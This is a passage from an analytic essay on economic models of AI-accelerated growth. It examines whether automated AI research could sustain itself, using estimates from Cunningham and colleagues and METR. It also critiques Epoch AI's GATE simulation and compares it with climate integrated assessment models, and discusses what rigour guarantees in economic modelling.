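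Their measure of technology is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing. For example, the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. They split the feedback into three factors, and acceleration sustains itself if

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1.$$

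$\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the percentage by which AI capability rises when efficiency rises by 1%, and $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the percentage by which effective research effort rises when capability rises by 1%. If their product is 1, a 1% rise in efficiency raises effective research effort by 1%, and the condition reduces to $\lambda>\beta$.

They estimated $\lambda/\beta$ from growth rates, as in the formula for human research. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and the computing that laboratories use for experiments, which gives a ratio of 1. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Across past models, tripling training compute has come with a gain of about seven points on this index, and they assumed that tripling efficiency has the same effect.

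They had almost no direct evidence on the remaining factor, so they calculated how large it would have to be. Each extra index point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. At that rate, a seven-point gain would nearly triple research effort, which is about the increase laboratories have needed in the past to triple efficiency again. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its Claude Opus 4.7, so the company would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research at least 15% more productive.

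Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain in engineers' productivity is about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. The 9% is that fourfold gain spread over 16 points, compounded, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, although it seems to be strengthening.

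### How much weight the 9% can bear

Two of the authors work at METR. In a note METR published, they call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. A few substitutions show how loose the calibration is.

The figure for algorithmic progress is from 2024, and the conclusion depends on which published estimate is used. Anson Ho of Epoch AI later estimated a tenfold yearly improvement across all stages of training. With the same growth in research effort, that figure raises $\lambda/\beta$ to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to 7%, which the 9% would exceed. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 2.5-fold yearly improvement for the initial training of the largest models, which raises the threshold to 18%, above the 9%.

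The 9% is also an average. If the first eight points each added 2% to productivity and the last eight each added 17%, the total would still be fourfold, but the current gain per point would be above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say the effect is probably increasing. But the survey asked about people's own productivity, and research also needs computing for experiments, so a fourfold gain for engineers means a smaller gain for research as a whole. The survey also appeared with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the one used to count the index points.

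Gundlach and colleagues also raise a problem with the structure. They find that algorithms have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones, which suggests that some new methods help only when more computing is available. At the extreme, better algorithms would stop helping soon after laboratories stopped adding chips. But laboratories with growing budgets have had good reason to look for methods that work at large scale. If chips became scarce, they might look for different methods, and we can't tell from past data how well they would succeed.

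### Acceleration that stops or stays narrow

Even if the condition holds today, it may not hold for long, because AI might improve some parts of model development much faster than others. Suppose that training depends on two processes that each use half the computing. Eliminating the computing needed for one would double overall efficiency, but any further gains would have to come from the other. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt".

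METR found something similar in a small experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human contributors spent about \$2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, according to interviews, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, so they are weak evidence about a whole laboratory.

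The feedback might also strengthen in AI research without reaching the rest of the economy. Research on algorithms is relatively easy to check, because researchers can measure whether a program runs faster. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the "narrow" capabilities that help with such work from the "broad" ones that raise output, and only narrow capabilities enter the condition. AI could improve rapidly at programming and mathematics but slowly at work where success is harder to judge. Someone forecasting GDP would need separate evidence that the gains spread to the rest of the economy.

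### What laboratories disclosed in 2026

Most of the evidence for the missing factor has to come from the AI companies, which published more in 2026 than before. Anthropic reported that each of its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also compared its researchers' decisions with those of its Claude models. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April, up from 50% for the previous year's models. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

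In September, Anthropic said that Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Engadget).

These figures show a large change in how the companies work, but none of them is the factor in the equation. More lines of code may not lead to more discoveries. A hundredfold increase in a share is hard to interpret unless OpenAI also discloses the starting share. Claude could lead a quarter of the research without speeding up the laboratory's progress if that quarter had never been a bottleneck.

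METR came closer to measuring speed in findings published on 5 November, after eleven weeks of examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. An Argentine news report, Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, adds that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with high uncertainty.

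This is the best evidence so far that the feedback is substantial, and it is newer than the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues. But it doesn't establish that the condition holds. In the idea production function, a single jump in research effort also speeds up technology growth for a while, until growth slows again as ideas get harder to find. And Anthropic kept adding computing during the year, whereas the test for self-sustaining acceleration holds computing fixed. METR found that people still direct most of the work, with AI as an assistant, although it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

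Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said in informal polls that it made them about twelve times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the newer model scored less than about five index points higher, reported productivity rose by more than 15% per point. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and a laboratory whose staff did twelve times as much useful research would probably have sped up by more than 1.9 times, unless something else was holding it back.

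Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic could remove confidential material from the report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that best supported the conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defends the decision by arguing that details of what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

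### The data that are still missing

Cunningham and colleagues say they would need data from the companies on how research spending divides between staff, computing for experiments and computing for running AI researchers. They found no data on the last of these. They also ask how much computing went into training models released since 2024, because without that figure nobody can say how much of recent progress came from better algorithms.

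A laboratory could estimate the missing factor by giving a more capable model to some of its teams, chosen at random, and comparing how much research the teams with and without it complete. It could also vary teams' staff and computing at random to learn how well one replaces the other, though this would be expensive. A cheaper substitute is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. These results would not reveal how to build a better model, so McCandlish's reason for secrecy applies less to them than to the material Anthropic removed from METR's report.

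### What the equation leaves out

Trammell, a co-author of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, told Epoch AI that economists rely too heavily on Jones's equation. He thinks it is useful for simple purposes but doubts that it holds far outside past experience, where automated research would take it.

Trammell's main complaint is that, in the equation, adding researchers always speeds up research. Even at $\lambda=0.5$, enough researchers can produce any rate of progress. He compares this to sending engineers into a factory to speed up an assembly line. More engineers help at first, but even an infinite number could improve only so much in five minutes. A sudden surge of millions of AI researchers might reach a similar limit while the equation still predicts faster progress.

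Trammell thinks forecasts based on the equation could be too high or too low. Adding an omitted bottleneck to a model lowers the forecast only if AI can't relieve that bottleneck. For example, large research teams are inefficient partly because people communicate slowly and each understands only part of the project. This has probably always slowed research, though writing and the internet have gradually eased the problem. AI could ease it much faster if a single large system did the work of several researchers and remembered all of it. In that case $\lambda$ would rise as AI improved, and a forecaster who kept it at its historical value would underestimate growth.

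Jones's equation also leaves out profit. It treats the supply of research effort as the only limit on progress, whereas in models based on Joseph Schumpeter's work, companies invest in research only if a patent or trade secret will protect their profits for long enough. If rivals overtake each new product within months, the investment may not pay. Trammell sees this risk in the market for language models, where customers quickly switch to whichever is best. In the simplest of these models, research depends only on spending, so automating it changes nothing. Trammell considers that conclusion too extreme and thinks Jones's account is nearer the truth, but rivalry between companies could still weaken the economic loop.

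Trammell cites work by James Bessen and a co-author, who argue that ideas have not become harder to find over the last century. Instead, they argue, companies increasingly spend on research that takes business from competitors and adds little to output. For instance, an online shop might invest billions to beat its rivals when customers would have been almost as well off at an ordinary supermarket. Economists who see research spending rise faster than productivity would then attribute the gap to ideas becoming harder to find, and overestimate $\beta$. If this is right, the technical obstacle to acceleration is smaller than Bloom and colleagues' ratio suggests, but automating research would not remove the wasteful competition.

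Evidence from the distant past doesn't resolve this. Michael Kremer's 1993 study of the last million years suggests that each doubling of population doubled the growth rate of productivity, which would put $\beta$ near zero. Trammell once took the contrast with Bloom's result as a sign that ideas were getting harder to find at an increasing rate. He no longer does, because early progress mostly meant feeding more people, whereas modern progress mostly means new and better goods, and the two may follow different rules. Despite his doubts about the equation, he thinks it more likely than not that growth will reach ten times its present rate within fifty years.

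## Large simulation models of the whole transition

Cunningham and colleagues held the amount of computing fixed, and Restrepo set its path in advance. In practice, the amount of computing that companies buy depends on what AI earns, which depends on what it can do. GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), a simulation that Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) describe in a paper of the same name, calculates computing purchases, AI's earnings and its abilities together. It has nearly 40 inputs, and Epoch AI runs a website where anyone can change most of them and see how growth changes.

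### How the loop runs

The simulation starts with world output of about \$110 trillion a year. An imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption and four kinds of investment: computing hardware, research on hardware, research on software, and all other capital, such as buildings and machinery.

Spending on hardware adds to the stock of computing, but chip factories take about two years to build, so the price rises steeply if the planner expands the stock quickly. At the default settings, adding 10% to the stock in a year costs about a third more than the chips' ordinary price, and adding 100% costs ten times the ordinary price. About 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

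In GATE, research spending improves both hardware and software. The model applies the idea production function to each, with money in place of researchers. Returns diminish quickly, and doubling a research budget speeds up progress by only about 10%. Better software improves every chip already in use, while better hardware helps only with new purchases. "Effective compute" is the stock of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of software. Erdil and colleagues measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs.

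The planner then splits effective compute between training AI and running it. Training widens the range of tasks AI can do, and running it supplies "digital workers". The number of digital workers at each task is the compute assigned to that task divided by the compute needed to match one person. The hardest tasks need a billion times as much compute per worker as the easiest.

Human and digital workers together perform the economy's tasks. If $X$ is the combined amount of all tasks and $K$ is other capital, output is

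$$Y=A\,X^{0.65}K^{0.35}.$$

The tasks combine with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, so scarce tasks limit total output. Total factor productivity (TFP), the $A$ in the equation, stays constant. Higher output funds more investment, which raises output again.

The planner chooses the whole path at once to maximise the lifetime welfare of a typical household, and knows exactly what each dollar will achieve. The model has no companies, prices or wages. A program starts with trial values for the planner's choices in every year and keeps adjusting them until welfare stops rising.

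### The curve from computing to automation

The method of converting computing power directly into the share of tasks AI can do comes from Tom Davidson's 2023 model. Davidson guessed how much training compute an AI would need to do every task and how much less it would need to do the first 20%, then drew a curve between the two. He used the model to estimate how suddenly advanced AI might arrive, and gave roughly even odds that AI would go from doing 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in under three years. Users of his model set the growth rate of AI spending themselves, instead of having a planner calculate it as in GATE.

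Erdil and colleagues put the requirement for full automation at $10^{36.5}$ effective FLOP, about 60 billion times the largest training run at the start of 2025. Better software counts towards this as well as more chips. They assume that AI can already do 10% of tasks and that the share stays there until training compute reaches about $10^{30.5}$. Between those points, the share of tasks AI can do is

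$$f=0.1+0.9\times\frac{\log_{10}C-30.5}{6},$$

where $C$ is effective training compute. Each tenfold increase in computing therefore automates another 15% of all tasks.

| Input | Default | Range users can choose | Basis for the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute for full automation, in effective FLOP | $10^{36.5}$ | $10^{33}$ to $10^{41}$ | Comparisons with the human brain and evolution |
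| Share of the distance to full automation (in powers of ten) over which new automation happens | 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.8 | Expectations for the next decade |
| Share of tasks automated at the start | 10% | 5% to 20% | Computing's share of world output, and a study of past automation |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.61 | 0.17 to 0.83 | Studies of capital and labour |

The first range, which spans a factor of 100 million, comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra. She estimated the computing needed for transformative AI partly from how much the brain appears to use. By Jones and Tonetti's reasoning, the elasticity may be too high.

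The second input, the point where the automation curve starts, has the strangest basis. Erdil and colleagues note that other researchers expect AI to become able to automate a lot of work within a decade, and that a decade of current trends would raise training compute about 100,000-fold. They therefore start the curve roughly there. But the model's planner spends more than a hundred times as much on AI as companies did in 2024, so it reaches that point far sooner. GATE also allows AI to do harder tasks by running for longer, which at the default settings is worth a 300-fold increase in training compute. The largest training run then has to grow only about 200-fold before new automation begins. The model predicts automation within two or three years, even though its starting point is based on an expectation about the next ten.

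### What the model projects

At the model's default settings, world output grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. For growth to reach 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth, AI must be able to do closer to 50 to 70% of tasks. The two researchers expected fast growth near full automation but were surprised to find it at these lower levels.

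The formula for free tasks explains this. If 30% of tasks became free and unlimited at an elasticity of 0.61, the combined amount of tasks would rise about 2.5-fold. Until other capital caught up, output would rise by at most 80%, which is equivalent to just over three years of growth at 20% a year. At Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, the limit would be about 40%. Growth above 20% therefore can't last long at any fixed level of automation. It continues in GATE because the planner's spending keeps raising the level of automation.

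In the model, the optimal investment in AI for 2025 is \$25 trillion, nearly a quarter of world output. Erdil and colleagues estimate that actual spending in 2024 was about \$200 billion. Potlogea and Ho explain that the world's workers earn about \$50 trillion a year, and much of this would go to AI after full automation. The potential income is so large that it is worth spending heavily to reach full automation a few years earlier.

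In the model's documentation, Epoch AI describes these figures as conditional forecasts, not as what it expects to happen, and says that the general patterns are more reliable than the numbers. Potlogea and Ho consider 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They conclude more broadly that AI can speed up growth more easily than they had thought, and that the world may be investing too little in AI.

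It is hard to conclude from GATE that investors are spending too little on AI. According to GATE, they should spend over a hundred times as much as they do, so either they are missing an extraordinary opportunity or the model is wrong about what the money would buy. Potlogea and Ho admit that GATE may be wrong in ways investors can see, but still treat the gap as some evidence of underinvestment. Investors might doubt that the next 200-fold increase in training would start to automate the economy, and GATE does not show that they are mistaken.

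### Omissions and add-ons

Some of GATE's omissions make its simulated growth too fast. Erdil and colleagues leave out the supply of training data, which could run short, and the regulations that reserve some work for people. They also assume that AI running on a computer can replace a person at any task, including physical ones, so nobody in the model has to build robots. Epoch AI's launch post, *GATE* (2025), gives this lack of robots as one reason the results are unrealistic.

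Other omissions make growth too slow, and the largest is technical progress outside AI. Because TFP is fixed, AI in GATE never discovers a better battery or a cheaper way to build houses. It also doesn't automate research on chips and software, where progress depends only on spending. GATE therefore omits most of the feedback from automated research that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues study, which is one of the most important ways AI could affect growth. Erdil and colleagues left this feedback out partly for mathematical reasons. They explain that, for many settings, including it would produce infinite consumption, and the program could no longer compare one path with another.

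Users can switch on three add-ons that slow the simulated transition. The first makes the planner undervalue research, because real companies capture only part of its benefits. The second makes the planner unsure how far automation can go. The third assumes that people who lose their work to AI never find other work, which makes the bottlenecks as severe as possible.

In Potlogea and Ho's first add-on, the planner counts only a tenth of the value of research. In the second, it assigns a 50% chance to automation stopping at 30% of tasks. Together, these add-ons cut initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still around 80 times the 2024 figure. Nearly all of the fall comes from the uncertainty about automation. When the third add-on is included too, output grows by 12% a year once AI can do 40% of tasks, and growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

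Potlogea and Ho regard this as a sign that the result is robust, but the test is limited because the second add-on changes only the planner's beliefs. The planner may fear that automation will stop at 30%, but in the simulation it always continues to 100%. None of the three add-ons tests a world in which adding computing power no longer automates more tasks, or in which building the robots takes ten years.

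They also worry that adding more bottlenecks would force the model to give the answer they wanted. That is a real danger, since a modeller who adds obstacles until growth looks sensible has learned nothing. But the default version is no more neutral than the others, because leaving robots out is also a choice, and it raises the model's predicted growth.

They conclude that people who put the chance of explosive growth this century below 1% or above 99% are overconfident, partly because some critics say GATE predicts too much growth and others say it predicts too little. The conclusion is reasonable, but this argument for it is weak. The errors from leaving out robots and technical progress cancel out only if they are about the same size, and GATE can't measure either one.

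### What economists made of it

Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, two economists who host a podcast, reviewed the model in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025). Benzell had commented on it while Epoch AI was building it. Before reading the paper, both put the chance of 23% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and their estimates hardly changed afterwards. Benzell reasoned that even if AI could do every office job tomorrow, there would be no time to build robots by 2027. He guessed that work people can do remotely makes up about a quarter of employment, so AI would have to take over all of it within two years to produce that growth.

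Their main criticism is that nothing justifies the automation curve. When Fradkin lowered the second input in the table from 0.55 to 0.4, the boom moved from 2027 to 2028. Benzell then chose the most pessimistic settings the website would accept and still got growth of 10% by about 2030. He thinks such a model should at least allow for growth not taking off. This further weakens the claim of robustness, because growth may be fast at every permitted setting only because Epoch AI permits no setting in which it stays slow.

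Benzell and Fradkin also object to the planner. Several laboratories race to train similar models, so much of their spending duplicates a rival's work, whereas the planner trains each model once. Benzell suggested dividing all training by five, though he conceded that this might delay automation by only a year. He would also let users set how much is saved, instead of having the planner choose. Governments influence saving through deficits and tax, and full automation would move income from workers to owners of capital, who may save a different share of it.

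They came to see GATE as a bridge between technologists and economists. Benzell said it was "not quite a practical tool yet", because it leaves out things that governments control, such as safety checks, licensing rules and budgets.

Philip Trammell made the most basic objection in his interview with Epoch AI. He doubts anyone can name an amount of computing sufficient to automate any particular kind of work. He said that drawing a curve from today to that point "just seems totally made up", and noted that GATE inherited the method from Davidson. Anson Ho, who helped choose GATE's inputs, agreed that the curve was pretty much made up and asked what else they could do.

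Trammell proposed waiting for data. Once AI has fully automated some tasks, or whole categories of work in time-use surveys, researchers can measure how the share of automated tasks rises as models get larger. They might find, for instance, that doubling a model's size halves the number of tasks left to people. They could then extend the measured trend instead of guessing where it ends. He praised METR's measurements of task length as the first real example of this approach, and hoped that records of how people use AI, such as Anthropic's Economic Index, would provide others. But he acknowledged that the data would come too late if AI went from automating almost nothing to almost everything very quickly.

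Ho's reply explains why the model includes the curve, but it doesn't make the curve more reliable. A modeller with no evidence about a relationship can still compare the results of several versions of it. GATE offers only one version, a straight line on a logarithmic scale that always ends at 100%, although Erdil and colleagues say their equations would work with any other.

### The precedent in climate economics

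Economists have argued about a similar kind of model for decades. In the early 1990s, William Nordhaus built DICE, an integrated assessment model of the climate. In the model, output produces carbon emissions, which raise the temperature, and a "damage function" gives the share of output lost at each temperature. A planner decides how much to spend on cutting emissions. Nordhaus shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for this work.

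DICE directly affected policy. In 2010 the US government used it and two similar models, FUND and PAGE, to estimate the harm done by one extra tonne of carbon dioxide. Regulators used the central estimate, \$21, to weigh the costs and benefits of rules on cars, appliances and power stations. The estimate depended heavily on the discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss counts than a present one. The central estimate assumed a rate of 3% a year. A rate of 5% gave about \$5, and 2.5% gave about \$35.

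Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, called integrated assessment models of climate change "close to useless" for policy analysis in *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013). He argued that modellers choose the discount rate more or less arbitrarily, that the damage functions have no basis in theory or data, and that the models provide no information about a climate catastrophe, which matters most. He also argued that the models seem more precise than they are, which misleads the people who use them.

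GATE's automation curve has the same role as DICE's damage function, and much the same weakness. In both cases the modeller picks a convenient shape and extends it to conditions nobody has observed. GATE's evidence is arguably weaker. Physicists can measure how carbon dioxide traps heat, so at least the first half of DICE rests on firm evidence. The best evidence behind GATE comes from scaling laws, which relate a model's size and training compute to its score on technical tests, not to the share of the world's work it could do.

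Defenders of the climate models replied that regulators can't avoid using a number. A government that ignores carbon when it sets fuel-economy standards has in effect valued the damage at zero. In 2008 a US appeals court rejected standards for that reason, saying that the value was certainly not zero. Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock argued in 2017 that the government should keep using the models and update them regularly as research improved. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency updated its central estimate to \$190 per ton of carbon dioxide, using newer evidence on damages and a lower discount rate.

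A ninefold rise in 13 years supports Pindyck's doubts about precision, even if inflation explains a little of it. The rise also supports the models' defenders, because researchers could find and replace the weak parts once someone had written them down.

The defenders' first argument doesn't apply well to AI. A regulator setting a fuel standard needs a value for each tonne of carbon, but no current decision about AI requires an estimate of world growth in 2027. The second argument applies better, provided someone collects the data Trammell describes. Climate economists could improve their damage functions by studying how hot years affect harvests and output. The equivalent for AI would be a record of which tasks each new generation of models fully automates, and at what cost.

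### The price of extra parts

GATE's size is useful for questions about investment. A task model with a fixed pace of automation can't show that believing in the automation curve implies spending trillions of dollars immediately. By calculating this, Potlogea and Ho exposed a conflict between the model's assumptions and investors' behaviour. The separate parts also help people locate a disagreement. Benzell, for example, accepted the method of counting digital workers but rejected the automation curve and the planner.

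Other parts of the model add detail without adding knowledge. Erdil and colleagues estimate how fast chips wear out from the records of 18,688 processors in a supercomputer. They also cap the world's computing based on how much heat the Earth can shed. Neither makes up for the uncertainty about how much computing full automation needs, which spans a factor of 100 million, and a reader who sees such careful work may assume that the curve received the same treatment. Fradkin would have dropped most of the detail about computing and used a single number for how much effective compute an extra dollar buys.

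Size also makes mistakes harder to notice. Epoch AI warns that the program sometimes fails to find the planner's best path, and suggests that users who get a surprising result change the inputs slightly to see whether the result holds. The model's main results surprised the people who built it, so this is an awkward test to leave to users. The paper also gives two different defaults for the highest possible efficiency of software, 10,000 times today's level in one place and 100,000 times in another. Someone who only wants to know how bottlenecks and the pace of automation affect growth could use the formula for free tasks, and would have to defend three numbers instead of the nearly 40 that GATE needs.

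## What rigour is and what it guarantees

People use "rigorous" for several qualities, and an economic model can have some of them without the others. For example, GATE derives its results from stated equations, but Trammell called its central curve made up, and both descriptions are accurate.

### Five meanings of the word

A derivation is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its assumptions are true. Its assumptions are explicit if they are all written down. A parameter is statistically identified if any other value of it would have produced different data. The parameters of the idea production function are only partly identified. If research effort has always grown three times as fast as technology, $\lambda=0.3$ with $\beta=0.9$ fits that history exactly as well as $\lambda=0.9$ with $\beta=2.7$. A result is numerically precise if it falls within a narrow range, and a model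 is realistic if its parts correspond to things in the economy it describes.

Sytsma's comparison of Tool World and Agent World shows how far these qualities can come apart.

| Meaning of "rigorous" | Sytsma's model |
|---|---|
| Valid derivation | Yes: each of the 1,000 runs follows from the equations and the values drawn |
| Explicit assumptions | Yes: he lists the inputs and grades the evidence for each |
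| Statistical identification | No: his range for agents per unit of hardware spans a factor of 1,000, with no direct evidence |
| Numerical precision | No: the threshold for restricting AI lies anywhere from 1.2 to 7.7 times annual GDP |
| Realism | No: every agent is safe and can replace people in all work |

A precise estimate can still be very uncertain. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66% has two decimal places, but Aghion and Bunel put other defensible inputs into the same formula and got 6.8%. Even a well-measured number can be wrong when a modeller uses it outside the setting where it was measured. Cartwright (2006), in *Well-Ordered Science*, gives the example of a fertiliser that passes careful trials. Farmers in another country then spread ten times the tested dose on steep slopes just before heavy rain, and poison the river. An economist who applies one firm's experience with an AI assistant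 to a whole economy takes a similar risk.

Economists who call a model rigorous usually mean that its conclusions follow validly from explicit assumptions, and the word has that meaning here. In an Oxford lecture, *Is Economics Queen of the Social Sciences?* (2025), the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright also requires evidence for the assumptions. She thinks economics can meet this standard only in "small worlds", where economists know how to treat every factor that matters and can calculate the factors' combined effect. An economy transformed by AI would be very far from a small world.

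A valid derivation guarantees that if every assumption holds, the conclusion does too. So if the conclusion is false, at least one assumption is false. When an assumption fails, the derivation guarantees nothing, although the conclusion may still be true for another reason.

Informal arguments often lack even this modest guarantee. The economist Dani Rodrik says in *Economics Rules* (2015) that economists use mathematics because they aren't clever enough to do without it. In prose, a writer can contradict an earlier assumption without noticing. An essay might never have revealed the conflict in GATE between a starting point based on the next ten years and automation within two or three.

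### Results that depend on the proof

Cartwright (2005), in *The Vanity of Rigour in Economics*, a chapter of Fontaine and Leonard's *The Experiment in the History of Economics*, thinks models often have to be unrealistic, though many critics object to this. Galileo rolled balls down a very smooth plane to learn what gravity contributes to motion when friction hardly interferes. In a model, a false assumption that removes other causes isolates one cause in the same way. It reveals that cause's tendency, which is what the cause contributes whatever else happens.

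Her example is a model by the economist Christopher Pissarides, in which unemployed people may lose their skills. Firms then expect less profit from hiring and create fewer jobs. In the model, unemployment persists from one period to the next if and only if skills are lost, because nothing else can make it persist. In a real economy other forces might hide the effect completely, but the model would still have shown what the loss of skills contributes.

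Economists agree on only a few general principles, such as that people pursue their own interests as best they can, and not much follows from those alone. To prove anything interesting, they have to add more specific assumptions. In Robert Lucas's well-known model of how money affects output, for example, everyone lives for two periods, nobody can store goods or leave an inheritance, and people trade in two markets that can't communicate. INET's *The map is not the territory*, an essay on the state of economics, compares such economies to Tolkien's Middle-earth.

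Details like these are included because the proof needs them, not because they remove rival causes, so the result may depend on them. Cartwright compares this to an experiment on how a body moves when no force acts on it, in which the physicist removes every force but runs all the trials on the surface of a sphere. The body always moves in a great circle, but this is because it is on a sphere, so the experiment doesn't show that bodies naturally move in circles.

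So a result proved with such assumptions is not evidence of a tendency elsewhere until someone shows that it holds without them. Economists test robustness mostly by putting back causes they had left out, and less often by varying the details that made the proof possible. Cartwright concludes that this kind of theory is "not rigorous enough", because economists seldom work out which assumptions the proof needs.

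The singularity in models of automated research depends on assuming constant exponents, which modellers do to make the equation easy to solve rather than to isolate a cause. Under that assumption, if $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$ by any amount, technology becomes infinite by a definite date. Any ceiling on technology's growth rate, however high, removes the singularity, because technology growing at a bounded rate cannot become infinite in finite time. Automated research still speeds up growth as long as $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$ and growth is well below the ceiling.

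Anyone can make this check because they can change the equation themselves. In *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010) argue that much theoretical work in economics already consists of such checks, as researchers refine a model and see whether its result still holds.

Cartwright's Oxford lecture includes a theorem that has held up well as its assumptions were relaxed. In 1785 Condorcet showed that if voters judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a larger group is more likely to reach the right decision by majority vote. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a jury of 11 is right about 75% of the time and an assembly of 101 about 98%. Later theorists relaxed these assumptions one by one, letting voters differ in ability as long as their average chance of being right stays above half, and allowing some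 kinds of influence between voters and more than two options.

Cartwright recommends applying such results to the world as tendencies, without the numbers. The 98% needn't hold outside the model. If all 101 voters copy the same newspaper columnist, for example, the assembly is right 60% of the time.

Other philosophers doubt that even tendencies carry over. Between 1994 and 1996, the US Federal Communications Commission auctioned several thousand licences to use the radio spectrum and raised \$20 billion, more than anyone in government or industry had expected. Northcott (2021), in *Economic theory and empirical science*, argues that nobody could have derived the design, whose rules ran to over 130 pages, from any theoretical model, although the press called the auction a triumph for game theory. Theorists suggested ideas, and experimenters then tested whole sets of rules on volunteers. Some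 tests produced bubbles in the bidding that theory had not predicted, and the effect of each rule depended on the other rules in place. In 2000 the Swiss government had the same theory available, but four companies colluded to buy its four licences for a fifteenth of the expected price.

Northcott concludes that theory is mainly useful for suggesting what to try. This may be too harsh on simple models, since he grants that textbook economics often predicts correctly, for example that black-market ticket prices will rise when two popular teams reach a final. Designing an auction also requires much more of a theory than predicting the direction of an effect. But his account of why the auction succeeded is worrying for models of AI, because no government can rehearse full automation the way the Commission could rehearse its auction.

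### The weakest step

In *Truth versus precision in economics*, Mayer (1993) complained about how economists divide their effort. A review of the book summarises his "principle of the strongest link" as the claim that economists writing a typical journal article concentrate on the formal step in their argument and neglect the others. The formal step becomes very strong, but the conclusion is only as secure as the weakest step.

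Suppose a derivation is 95% likely to be correct and, independently, an assumption about the world is 30% likely to be true. Checking the derivation until it is certain raises the chance that both hold from 28.5% to 30%. Replacing the assumption with an equally useful one that is 60% likely to be true would instead raise it to 57%.

Mayer's complaint partly fits Jones and Tonetti's study, which combines exact equations with a history of automation taken from ChatGPT. But they pointed out this weakness themselves and used the model to calculate how much depends on it. Cunningham and colleagues went further and used their equations to work out how large the factor they couldn't measure would have to be. Mayer's complaint is therefore a good one against authors who refine the derivation and stop there, but those who use the derivation to find the weakest assumption are doing what he asked for.

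Where data are plentiful, economists can even measure how much a model misses. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a measure called completeness:

$$\text{completeness}=\frac{\text{error of a naive rule}-\text{error of the model}}{\text{error of a naive rule}-\text{lowest achievable error}}.$$

If a naive rule has an error of 100, the model 40 and the best possible rule 20, the model is 75% complete, because it cuts the error by 60 out of a possible 80. Flexible machine-learning programs can approximate the best possible rule, since they find almost any pattern in the data. By this measure, simple economic models of how people value lotteries, or cooperate in repeated games, are nearly complete.

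A low completeness score suggests that the equations miss something. If the score is high and the errors are still large, only new kinds of data will help. Liang also argues that a model that predicts imperfectly in many settings can be more valuable than one that predicts very well in a single setting, because people can use it to apply what they learn in one setting to another. All of this requires many observed outcomes. No such outcomes exist for an economy in which machines do all the work, so nobody can calculate the completeness of Agent World.

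In 2015 Paul Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for his work on growth, coined the term "mathiness" for writing in which the words are only loosely connected to the mathematics, so that an author can prove one thing and appear to have proved another. He did not object to mathematics done well. When Robert Solow wrote about capital in 1956, for example, the word referred to a symbol in his equations, an entry in the national accounts, and machines that anyone could see. In 2016 Romer added that a long derivation can hide an assumption that determines the answer but whose truth is unknown.

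Writers on AI and growth make similar slips, mostly without any sign of bad faith. Sytsma misdescribed how his 3.6-fold gap arises, and different studies measure "the share of tasks automated" from different starting points. Readers can find both problems because the authors wrote down what they calculated. Such problems would be much harder to catch in an essay that predicted "vastly faster growth" from "widespread automation".

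### Questions that nobody models

A literature can mislead by what it leaves out, even if it contains no mistakes. George Akerlof argued in *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics* (2020) that economists reward "hard" work, meaning precise work, at the expense of importance. Researchers who want jobs and publications learn to avoid important questions they could only approach with softer methods. One of his examples is the profession's failure to foresee the 2008 financial crisis. The bias is difficult to correct because no single paper contains an error for a referee to find.

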